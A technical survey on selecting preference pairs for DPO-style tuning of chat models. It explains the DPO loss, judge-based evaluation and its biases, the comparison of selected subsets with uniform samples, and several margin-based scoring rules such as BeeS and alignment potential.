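# Data Selection and Uniform Sampling in Preference Tuning: Quality or Quantity

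## Preference data and how the question can be tested

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of chat models. The model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (the better one) and one marked rejected. Training shifts the model towards the kind of response that labellers chose. Public collections hold tens of thousands of pairs or more, but some labels are doubtful, and in some pairs the two responses hardly differ. Some research groups therefore score the pairs for quality and train only on the best-scoring fraction. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reported that training on 10% of a widely used dataset, picked by their method, gave scores 3 to 8 points higher on a chat benchmark than training on the full dataset.

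When a model tuned on a selected tenth of the preference pairs outperforms one tuned on the full dataset, the quality of the selected pairs may not be the reason, because a tenth picked without regard to quality might have done so too. The control for this is uniform sampling, in which every pair has the same chance of inclusion (papers usually call it "random"). Beating a uniformly sampled subset of the same size shows that the selection method helps.

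### The pairs and who labels them

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid, and good ones take a lot of work to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judging which of two responses is better is often easier than writing a good one. This is much of the appeal of preference pairs.

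Three datasets recur in the experiments. Reddit TL;DR, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), contains 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. UltraFeedback, from the paper *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

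UltraFeedback replaces the human labeller with a strong language model. Cui and colleagues argue that such labels cost less and improve as the labelling models improve. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a large model in place of people, to cut costs and keep large comparisons under control. A reward model can also label responses. It is a network that gives a single response a numerical score meant to reflect human preference, and the higher-scoring of two responses becomes the chosen one.

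No labeller is perfectly reliable. On TL;DR, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On HH, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste and some from error. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes the usual "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, which takes the top-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The quality gap within a pair therefore depends partly on chance, and a selection method can use the resulting variation between pairs.

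It also matters who wrote the responses. On-policy responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy responses come from other models or from people. To make on-policy pairs, researchers usually keep UltraFeedback's prompts and generate new responses with their own model. Deng and colleagues used a version in which an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model wrote five candidates per prompt, and the candidates scored highest and lowest by PairRM, a reward model, formed the pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, used similar pairs labelled by a different reward model, ArmoRM. These pairs differ from the original UltraFeedback pairs in both writer and labeller, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*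 avoids this problem by relabelling the original off-policy pairs with PairRM as well. The same dataset can also be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. When Deng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 on the pairs written by the instruction-tuned model, the data were off-policy.

### From a pair to a loss

Most methods for learning from pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

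$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. When a reward model supplies the two rewards, their difference is the pair's explicit reward margin.

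The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs with this formula, then train the language model by trial and error to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning). A parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known exact solution of that second step. For the best possible model $\pi^*$, the logarithm of each response's probability is

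$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

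$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\pi_\theta$ to lower the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all pairs. $g_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since tuning began, and $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The implicit rewards of the two responses are $\beta g_w$ and $\beta g_l$. Each is positive if tuning has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The implicit reward margin is $\beta\,(g_w - g_l)$.

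In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it slightly favours the rejected response. These values are large in magnitude because each is a sum over all the words of a response. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Later in training, $\pi_\theta$ assigns the two responses −37 and −45, so the chosen response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.7, the margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.313.

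The same gap means something quite different under another $\beta$. The last column of this table gives the pair's remaining influence on the parameters as a share of its initial influence. It comes from the gradient of the loss, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$.

| $\beta$ | Implicit reward margin | Loss | Remaining pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 54% |
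| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 1% |

When $\beta$ is high, a small move away from the reference model lowers the loss on a pair enough that the pair soon stops contributing to training, whereas a low $\beta$ keeps it contributing for longer. Deng and colleagues used 0.1 for most runs and 0.5 for TL;DR, and when they tried 0.01 they found that fewer pairs were enough. The number of pairs that seems necessary therefore depends partly on $\beta$.

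The loss depends only on the gap, so a model that moved to −42 and −50 would have the same loss as in the example, even though the chosen response would be less likely than it was before tuning.

### Scoring the tuned model

Open-ended chat has no answer key, so most of the experiments use another language model as the judge. The judge receives a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But when GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers in both orders, its verdict was consistent in only 65% of cases, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. A common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree.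 The study also tested for bias towards longer answers by padding answers with a restated list that added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

AlpacaEval 2.0 is the benchmark that matters most for this subject. It has 805 prompts. The tuned model answers each of them, GPT-4 Turbo has answered them already, and GPT-4 Turbo also serves as judge and gives the probability that the tuned model's answer is the better one. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. (The first version of AlpacaEval uses the same prompts with a much weaker opponent, text-davinci-003, so scores of 80 or 90% on it are no cause for surprise.)

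Longer answers can inflate the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its score against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the prompt is, and the difference in length, with very large differences counting for progressively less. Then they set the length term to zero and average the predictions. Under this measure, the same change in instructions moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to the one human voters produce on Chatbot Arena (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). The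 correction matters for data selection because a scoring rule that happens to pick pairs with long chosen responses can teach a model to write long answers.

Judges have improved since. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity effects an order of magnitude smaller than those in studies of 2023-era judges. Judge quality still varied widely. On a set of hard comparisons, chance-corrected agreement was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias also differs between model families, so a correction tuned to one judge may fail on another. The improvement in judges does little for the older selection experiments, whose scores come from GPT-4-era judges. The same judge can also give different results when re-run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge's ranking of Claude Opus 4.5 above the smaller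 Haiku 4.5 reversed between re-runs of the same benchmark.

### Selection gain and quantity gain

Suppose a dataset has $N$ pairs and a method selects $k$ of them. Three training runs, alike in everything but the data, give three scores: $S$ after training on the $k$ selected pairs, $U$ after training on $k$ uniformly sampled pairs, and $F$ after training on all $N$. The selection gain is $S - U$, what choosing the pairs added at a fixed number. The quantity gain is $F - U$, what the other $N - k$ pairs added when nobody chose. The figure that makes headlines is the difference between the two:

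$$S - F = (S - U) - (F - U)$$

A positive $S - F$ can therefore come from a large selection gain, or from a quantity gain below zero, in which case the selection rule may have done nothing. Three invented cases share the same headline, "10% of the data beats all of it by 3 points":

| Case | $U$ | $S$ | $F$ | $S - F$ | Selection gain | Quantity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 17 | +3 | +8 | +5 |
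| B | 20 | 20 | 17 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 24 | 20 | 17 | +3 | −4 | −7 |

In case A, the rule selected much better pairs than chance would. In case B, any tenth of the data would have worked as well. In case C, the rule did harm, but a practitioner who compared only $S$ with $F$ would still adopt it.

Case C occurs in practice. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR and had GPT-4 judge the results. The full dataset gave a win rate of 36.75%, and 2,000 uniformly sampled pairs gave 46.5%. One of the selection rules they compared picks pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from a reward model. It reached 42%, better than the full dataset but worse than the uniform sample. On HH, the full dataset did better than the uniform sample, 92% to 84.25%. A negative quantity gain doesn't necessarily mean that the extra pairs are bad. Each run made two passes over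 its data, so training on the full dataset also took many more updates at the same learning rate, and the model could have overshot.

Both gains depend on $k$. As $k$ approaches $N$, the selected subset includes nearly all the data and the three scores converge. A gain at 10%, the usual fraction in Deng and colleagues' work, is therefore not comparable with one at 40%, the fraction Huang and colleagues kept in their comparison of scoring rules.

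Both gains are also differences between two noisy scores. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) puts the standard error of a raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate at up to 1.9 points, from the limited number of prompts alone. If the two evaluations are independent, their difference has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so a selection gain of 3 points is barely distinguishable from none. Because both models answer the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise. AlpacaEval prints a much smaller error beside the length-controlled win rate (at most 0.26 in the same work), but that error describes the fit of the regression and leaves out the sampling of prompts, so it can't be used here. $U$ also depends on which pairs were drawn, which makes a single uniform sample a weaker control than the average of several.

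### Where "less is more" came from

The idea that a small, good dataset can beat a large one came to this field from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preference pairs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully curated prompts and responses. In a blind comparison, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. In smaller tests with 2,000 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, filtering for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Enlarging the filtered dataset up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

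Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, automated curation by having ChatGPT grade the 52,002 examples of the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained on this subset beat models trained on the full dataset on four sets of test prompts. They also beat models trained on a control subset of 9,000 random examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 after training on the random subset, 38.8 on the selected one and 40.9 on the full dataset. Compared with the random subset, selection therefore added about 1.9 points and using all the data added about 4.

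## How preference pairs are scored for quality

Each Alpaca example has one response, so ChatGPT could grade it on its own. A preference pair has two, and most metrics for pairs measure the gap between them. Some researchers keep the pairs with the largest gap because those labels are the least likely to be wrong. Others keep the pairs with the smallest gap because a model can learn from similar responses it can't yet tell apart. Researchers also measure the gap in different ways, and two measurements of the same pair can give opposite results.

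### The explicit reward margin

The cheapest measurement is the explicit reward margin, which needs only a reward model's scores for the two responses:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Computing the margin $m_{\text{ex}}$ takes two passes of the reward model per pair and no training. Deng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork that led its size class on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Keeping the pairs with the largest $m_{\text{ex}}$ assumes that a wide margin means a reliable label, which is true under the Bradley-Terry model as long as the reward model is accurate on the kind of text in the dataset.

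Deng and colleagues keep the sign of the margin, while Huang and colleagues take its absolute value, $|m_{\text{ex}}|$. The two methods give the same result when the reward model that computes the margins also labelled the pairs, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because the chosen response then always has the higher reward. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, though, GPT-4 supplied the labels and the Skywork model supplied the margins, so a negative margin means that the two models disagree. Taking the absolute value would hide this disagreement and could move some of the most disputed pairs to the top of the ranking.

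Two good reward models can also disagree. Deng and colleagues looked at pairs made from the responses that one strong reward model had scored highest and lowest for a prompt. These pairs should have been clear-cut, but some were ambiguous under a second reward model with a similar RewardBench score.

### The level and spread of response scores

A margin leaves out how good the responses are. Two excellent responses with scores of 9 and 8 have the same margin as two poor ones with scores of 3 and 2. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore give each prompt two coordinates. If its responses have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the coordinates are their average and their variance:

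$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \mu)^2$$

The average measures absolute response quality and can be used as a metric on its own. The "Quality-Only" rule keeps the third of the data with the highest quality scores. The variance extends the margin to more than two responses. With exactly two, each score lies half the margin away from the average, so $\sigma^2 = (s_1 - s_2)^2/4$, and ranking by variance is the same as ranking by absolute margin. With the four responses of UltraFeedback, the variance also reflects responses outside the training pair.

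Lee and colleagues look for pairs with a high average score and low variance, meaning that the responses are good and hard to tell apart. They set aside the third of the data with the highest variance, then keep the half of the remainder with the higher average scores. They reason that a large spread in scores makes the preference obvious, so the model learns little from it. Deng and colleagues instead prefer pairs with a large margin between the scores.

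Neither coordinate depends on which response a labeller chose, so a research group can compute both first and then pay for labels only on the data it keeps. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about 67 US cents and their own scoring about half a cent.

The scores can come from a language model acting as judge, from a reward model, or from a comparison with a reference answer. In the comparison method, GPT-4o writes the reference answer, an embedding model turns it and each response into vectors, and each response's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference answer's. This assumes that good answers resemble GPT-4o's. On about 5,200 pairs with human labels, the response people preferred had the higher similarity score roughly 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

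The source of the scores can change a prompt's position on the map. One UltraFeedback prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer with no surrounding sentence. One of the four responses is just the correct name, LaVern Baker. GPT-4 rated all four as about equally mediocre, between 2.5 and 3.25, and placed the correct response third. The similarity scores put the correct response far ahead, at 1.0, with the others at 0.22 or less.

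A reward model trained only on preference pairs may not score different prompts on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The added constant cancels out of margins, but it can change a ranking of prompts by average reward. A judge that rates every response from 1 to 5 against written criteria is at least intended to use a common scale.

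### Prompt quality and instruction-following difficulty

Some prompts are vague, trivial or garbled, and no pair of responses to them is worth much. Researchers often infer the quality of a prompt from the responses it gets. Evolving alignment (eva), a method in which a language model rewrites existing prompts to produce new training data, starts from the prompts whose pairs have the largest explicit margins. In Huang and colleagues' version of it, the model writes five responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The prompt's score is then

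$$q(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

The assumption is that the model can learn something from a prompt on which it sometimes does well and sometimes badly. But drawing more responses, or drawing them with more randomness, also tends to widen the range for the same prompt. Deng and colleagues remark that ambiguous pairs in on-policy data usually come with low-quality prompts, which partly supports using the margin this way.

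Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) approaches the prompt more directly, by measuring how much it helps a language model to predict the response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, defined it as a ratio of two losses:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

$L(y \mid x)$ is the average loss per word when the model predicts the response with the prompt, and $L(y)$ is the same average without it. If the loss is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, the IFD is 0.6. Li and colleagues designed the score for supervised fine-tuning, where each example has one response. They first tuned the model briefly on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar instructions, and then used it to score the whole dataset. They kept examples with high scores, reasoning that a prompt helps little when the model hasn't learned to follow that kind of instruction.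 They dropped examples with scores above 1, where the prompt makes the response harder to predict, because the prompt and response probably don't belong together.

Deng and colleagues turned this into a metric for pairs by taking a difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{IFD}} = \text{IFD}(x,y_w) - \text{IFD}(x,y_l)$$

Scoring a pair takes four passes of one language model, two for each response. One of the paper's comparison rules, "Low-Gap", samples from pairs whose scores differ by at most 0.1, to represent the view that pairs of very similar responses are the most useful. The paper describes IFD slightly differently from Li and colleagues, calling it an exponential form of pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the prompt makes the response. That depends on the drop in loss rather than the ratio of the losses, and the two can order responses differently.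 For example, a drop from 4.0 to 2.4 is larger than a drop from 1.0 to 0.5, but the ratio is lower in the second case (0.5 compared with 0.6).

At best, the difference shows which response fits the prompt more closely, because a false answer can be as predictable from the prompt as a true one. Neither version uses anyone's preferences.

### The implicit reward margin

The implicit reward margin needs no reward model, only a tuned language model and the reference model from which it started. It compares how far tuning has raised the log-probability of each response:

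$$m_{\text{im}} = \beta\,(g_w - g_l)$$

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, count four passes to score each pair, since each response has to go through both models. Deng and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the margin, which doesn't affect the ranking but makes every margin ten times larger when $\beta = 0.1$.

Every margin is zero before tuning begins, so selecting data before training requires a separate model that has already been tuned. Deng and colleagues tune a small model on a random sample of the data. Qi and colleagues use a preference-tuned Llama-3 model and its checkpoint from before preference tuning. On one dataset, they took 83 minutes to score the pairs and train on the selected tenth, compared with 126 minutes to train on everything. Training on a tenth of the data would take about 13 minutes at the same rate, so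 scoring probably took most of the 83.

Huang and colleagues avoid the extra tuning by borrowing a reward from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a relative of DPO that has no reference model:

$$\hat r_{\text{Sim}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. This is a different quantity under the same name. DPO's implicit reward measures how much tuning has changed the probability of a response, whereas SimPO's measures how probable the response is per word. A model that has never seen a preference pair still has non-zero SimPO margins, and they favour whatever text it finds most predictable.

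Researchers also disagree about which implicit margins to select. Deng and colleagues select large positive margins, which they take as confirmation that the label is right. Huang and colleagues test, as a baseline, a rule that keeps the smallest absolute margins, where the model is closest to undecided. Qi and colleagues keep the smallest signed margins because each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})$. Among pairs with a margin of zero or more, those nearest zero therefore have the most influence on the parameters, with a weight of up to 0.5.

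As the margin falls below zero, however, the weight keeps rising towards 1. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, because the scoring model has scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. But their ranking uses numerical rather than absolute value, so the most negative pairs come first. This is useful if the label is right, because the pair then corrects a mistake in the model, but if the label is wrong, it puts a labelling error at the top of the list.

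Long responses tend to have implicit rewards of larger magnitude, so Qi and colleagues also define a version that divides each response's reward by its length before subtracting.

### Difficulty as validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, rank pairs by how hard they are to learn. Their direct measure of this is the "learned step", the point in training after which the implicit margin of a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Finding it means evaluating the model after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. As a substitute they use the DPO loss on pairs that the scoring model hasn't trained on:

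$$\text{VL}(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log \sigma(m_{\text{im}})$$

They randomly split the dataset into halves, train a model on each half, and use it to score the other half. Three such splits give six models and three scores for every pair, whose average is the pair's difficulty. Scoring only unseen pairs matters because a model can have a low loss on a pair just because it trained on it. For each of the four models they test, the ranking of pairs by average validation loss closely matches the ranking by average learned step, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.93.

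The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires six training runs on half the data, equivalent to three runs on all of it, before the final model begins training. The resulting score is specific to the model, which Gao and colleagues want because they think a pair can be too hard for a small model but suitable for a larger one.

The loss depends only on the implicit margin and falls as the margin rises. Apart from the averaging, ranking pairs from low to high validation loss is therefore the same as ranking them from high to low signed margin. Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest loss, so they select from the end of the ranking that Qi and colleagues discard. Both groups call high-loss pairs difficult, but Qi and colleagues regard difficulty as a sign of value, while Gao and colleagues regard too much of it as harmful.

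### How closely the margins agree

The explicit and implicit margins rank pairs differently, so the choice between them matters. Deng and colleagues plotted one against the other for the pairs in UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins of every size, including strongly negative ones, and the reverse was also true. The other datasets they examined showed the same pattern.

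By contrast, implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly. Gao and colleagues found similar stability in the order in which models learn pairs. The order of 300 test pairs stayed much the same across 40 training runs that varied the training data and the random seed, with ten runs for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

When a small model and a larger one agree on scores, the small model can score pairs for the larger one. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because models that learn from similar labels can acquire the same bias, for instance towards long responses, and will then make the same scoring mistakes.

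The weak correlation between the two kinds of margin means that either one of them is a poor measure of the quality gap or they measure different things. If both measured the same gap with modest errors, they would usually both be large for the same pairs. Deng and colleagues think the two margins measure different things and conclude that a reliable score needs both. Huang and colleagues also combine them, but they subtract the implicit margin, while Deng and colleagues count a larger one in a pair's favour.

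### Alignment potential

The subtraction follows from the mathematics of DPO. A perfectly tuned model's implicit margin equals the explicit one, so the difference between the two is the distance that the model still has to cover:

$$M_{+} = m_{\text{ex}} - m_{\text{im}}$$

A pair scores high when the gap between its two responses is large under the reward model (the explicit margin) but still small under the language model (the implicit margin). One of Huang and colleagues' examples asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same thing. Its explicit margin of 6.9 would make it a good pair by that metric alone, but its implicit margin is already 6.3. Only 0.6 remains to be learned, so they count the pair as low in quality.

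$M_{+}$ fails when the reward model is wrong. In another example from the same dataset, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and says to write "No answer" if the accompanying text doesn't give the information. The text doesn't, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than "No answer", so the wrong answer became the chosen response. The language model gave the wrong answer a lower implicit reward than the correct one, −8.9 against −3.4, for a margin of −5.5. $M_{+}$ is then $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair ranks among the best.

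Huang and colleagues' remedy is to take absolute values first, which gives the alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |m_{\text{ex}}| - |m_{\text{im}}|$$

The Zulu pair now scores $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the average of about 1.3. They want a low score here because training on this pair would push the model away from a correct answer. As a check, they took the top tenth of the data under each formula and had GPT-4 judge 1,000 of the selected pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's label notably more often on the pairs $M_{AP}$ selected.

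The absolute value does this by discarding the direction of the language model's preference. A pair with margins of 6.2 and −5.5 gets the same score as one with 6.2 and 5.5, although the model ranks the first pair in the opposite order to its label and has almost finished learning the second. If the label on the first pair is correct, the model could learn a lot from it, but the metric gives it a low score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong contradiction may be a mistake by the language model that training should correct, but they consider a bad label the greater risk.

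The balance between the two terms depends on $\beta$, which multiplies the implicit margin. Pairs are ranked almost entirely by largest explicit margin when $\beta$ is close to zero, and almost entirely by smallest absolute implicit margin when $\beta$ is very large.

To compute alignment potential in practice, Huang and colleagues use SimPO's reward for the implicit term. They divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit margin by a weight $\alpha$, a parameter that neither margin has alone. In their comparison of metrics, they set $\alpha$ to 1.0 for one dataset and 2.5 for two others. They list the need to tune such a parameter as a limitation.

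### BeeS

Deng and colleagues' method is BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection. It has three steps.

The first produces a tuned model with little compute by running DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset. This model only scores data, and the final model can be larger. The stated justification is that the margins of small and larger models are strongly correlated.

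The second step is to compute both margins for every pair in the dataset. The explicit margin comes from the Skywork reward model, and the implicit one from the small Llama model before and after its tuning.

The third step turns the margins into a single score. The two have different ranges, so each first becomes a number between 0 and 1. A margin $m$ below a lower limit $L$ counts as $L$, a margin above an upper limit $U$ counts as $U$, and the position in between gives

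$$p = \frac{\text{clip}(m, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

They treat $p$ as the probability, judging by that margin alone, that the chosen response really is the better one. Two such probabilities combine by a formula from Bayesian statistics:

$$P = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}$$

The pairs with the highest $P$ form the training set, after any with a negative margin are removed. The formula for $P$ is equivalent to multiplying the odds from the two margins. With limits of −8 and 8, an explicit margin of 5 gives $p = 13/16$, or odds of 13 to 3, and an implicit margin of 0.5 gives odds of 8.5 to 7.5. Their product is 110.5 to 22.5, or a probability of 0.83.

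Multiplying the odds is correct if the two margins' errors are independent given the true preference, and if both responses were equally likely to be preferred beforehand. The linear mapping from margin to probability is used for convenience. Deng and colleagues note that a proper estimate would need examples whose true preference is known, and such labels are usually missing. $P$ is therefore best read as a ranking score.

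The choice of limits also affects the score. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 for both margins and chose $U$ from the data so that few pairs lie above it. When $U$ is much larger than 2, a margin of zero gives a $p$ well below one half, so a weak margin lowers the pair's score. A margin at or below $L$ gives $p = 0$ and makes the whole score 0, and a margin at or above $U$ makes it 1, unless the other margin is at the opposite limit.

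### Four pairs under eight rules

Four invented pairs show how much the choice of rule matters. Their explicit and implicit margins, in that order, are A (6, 5), B (5, 0.5), C (1, 0.2) and D (6.2, −5.5). D has the same margins as the Zulu pair. The budget allows two of the four. The table gives each pair's value under each rule. It uses the same implicit margins for every rule, although the research groups compute them differently. The BeeS row uses limits of −8 and 8.

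| Rule | A | B | C | D | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6.2 | D, A |
| Largest signed implicit margin | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −5.5 | A, B |
| Smallest signed implicit margin | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −5.5 | D, C |
| Smallest absolute implicit margin | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | C, B |
| Largest $M_{+}$ | 1 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 11.7 | D, B |
| Largest alignment potential | 1 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | B, A |
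| Highest BeeS score | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.59 | A, B |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 5.50 | A, B |

There are six ways to choose two pairs out of four, and these rules produce five of them. Only A with C is missing.

Pair D causes much of the disagreement. Its explicit margin, from the reward model, strongly supports its label, while its implicit margin, from the language model, strongly contradicts it. D ranks first under three of the rules and last under four. Under BeeS with these limits it scores 0.59, slightly above C, because the high explicit margin offsets the low implicit one. If the budget allowed three pairs, D would qualify on its score, and only the separate ban on negative margins would exclude it. With Deng and colleagues' lower limit of −2 and an upper limit above 6.2, D scores zero even without the ban.

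Alignment potential and BeeS keep the same two pairs here, but for different reasons. BeeS ranks A first because both margins support its label. Alignment potential ranks B first and keeps A only narrowly, because A's implicit margin is already almost as large as its reward model margin. If the weight on the implicit margin rises by 5%, A's score drops to 0.75 and C's to 0.79, so C replaces A.

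## What theory says about selection and uniform sampling

In the four-pair example, BeeS and the rule that prefers the smallest signed implicit margin kept opposite halves of the data. Several research groups have tried to settle such disagreements with proofs. These proofs hold for simplified models, in which rewards are linear in known features or a language model has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Whether the results apply in practice depends largely on whether these assumptions resemble real preference data.

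### Label noise and parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues justify selecting pairs with large margins by an argument about labelling errors. They assume a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numerical features, $\omega^*$ holds the true weight of each feature, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a pair of responses, $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between their feature lists, and $m = \langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$ is the true margin, which they assume is positive. The labeller judges by $m + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is an error from outside the linear model, such as a human slip or a fault in a reward model used for labelling. The label therefore favours $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(m+\zeta)$.

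Training looks for the weights $\omega$ with the lowest expected loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the first-order condition, which simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega \rangle)\,\Delta\phi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m+\zeta)\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

In words, the fitted probabilities must match the labeller's on average. Without errors, the true weights satisfy this condition.

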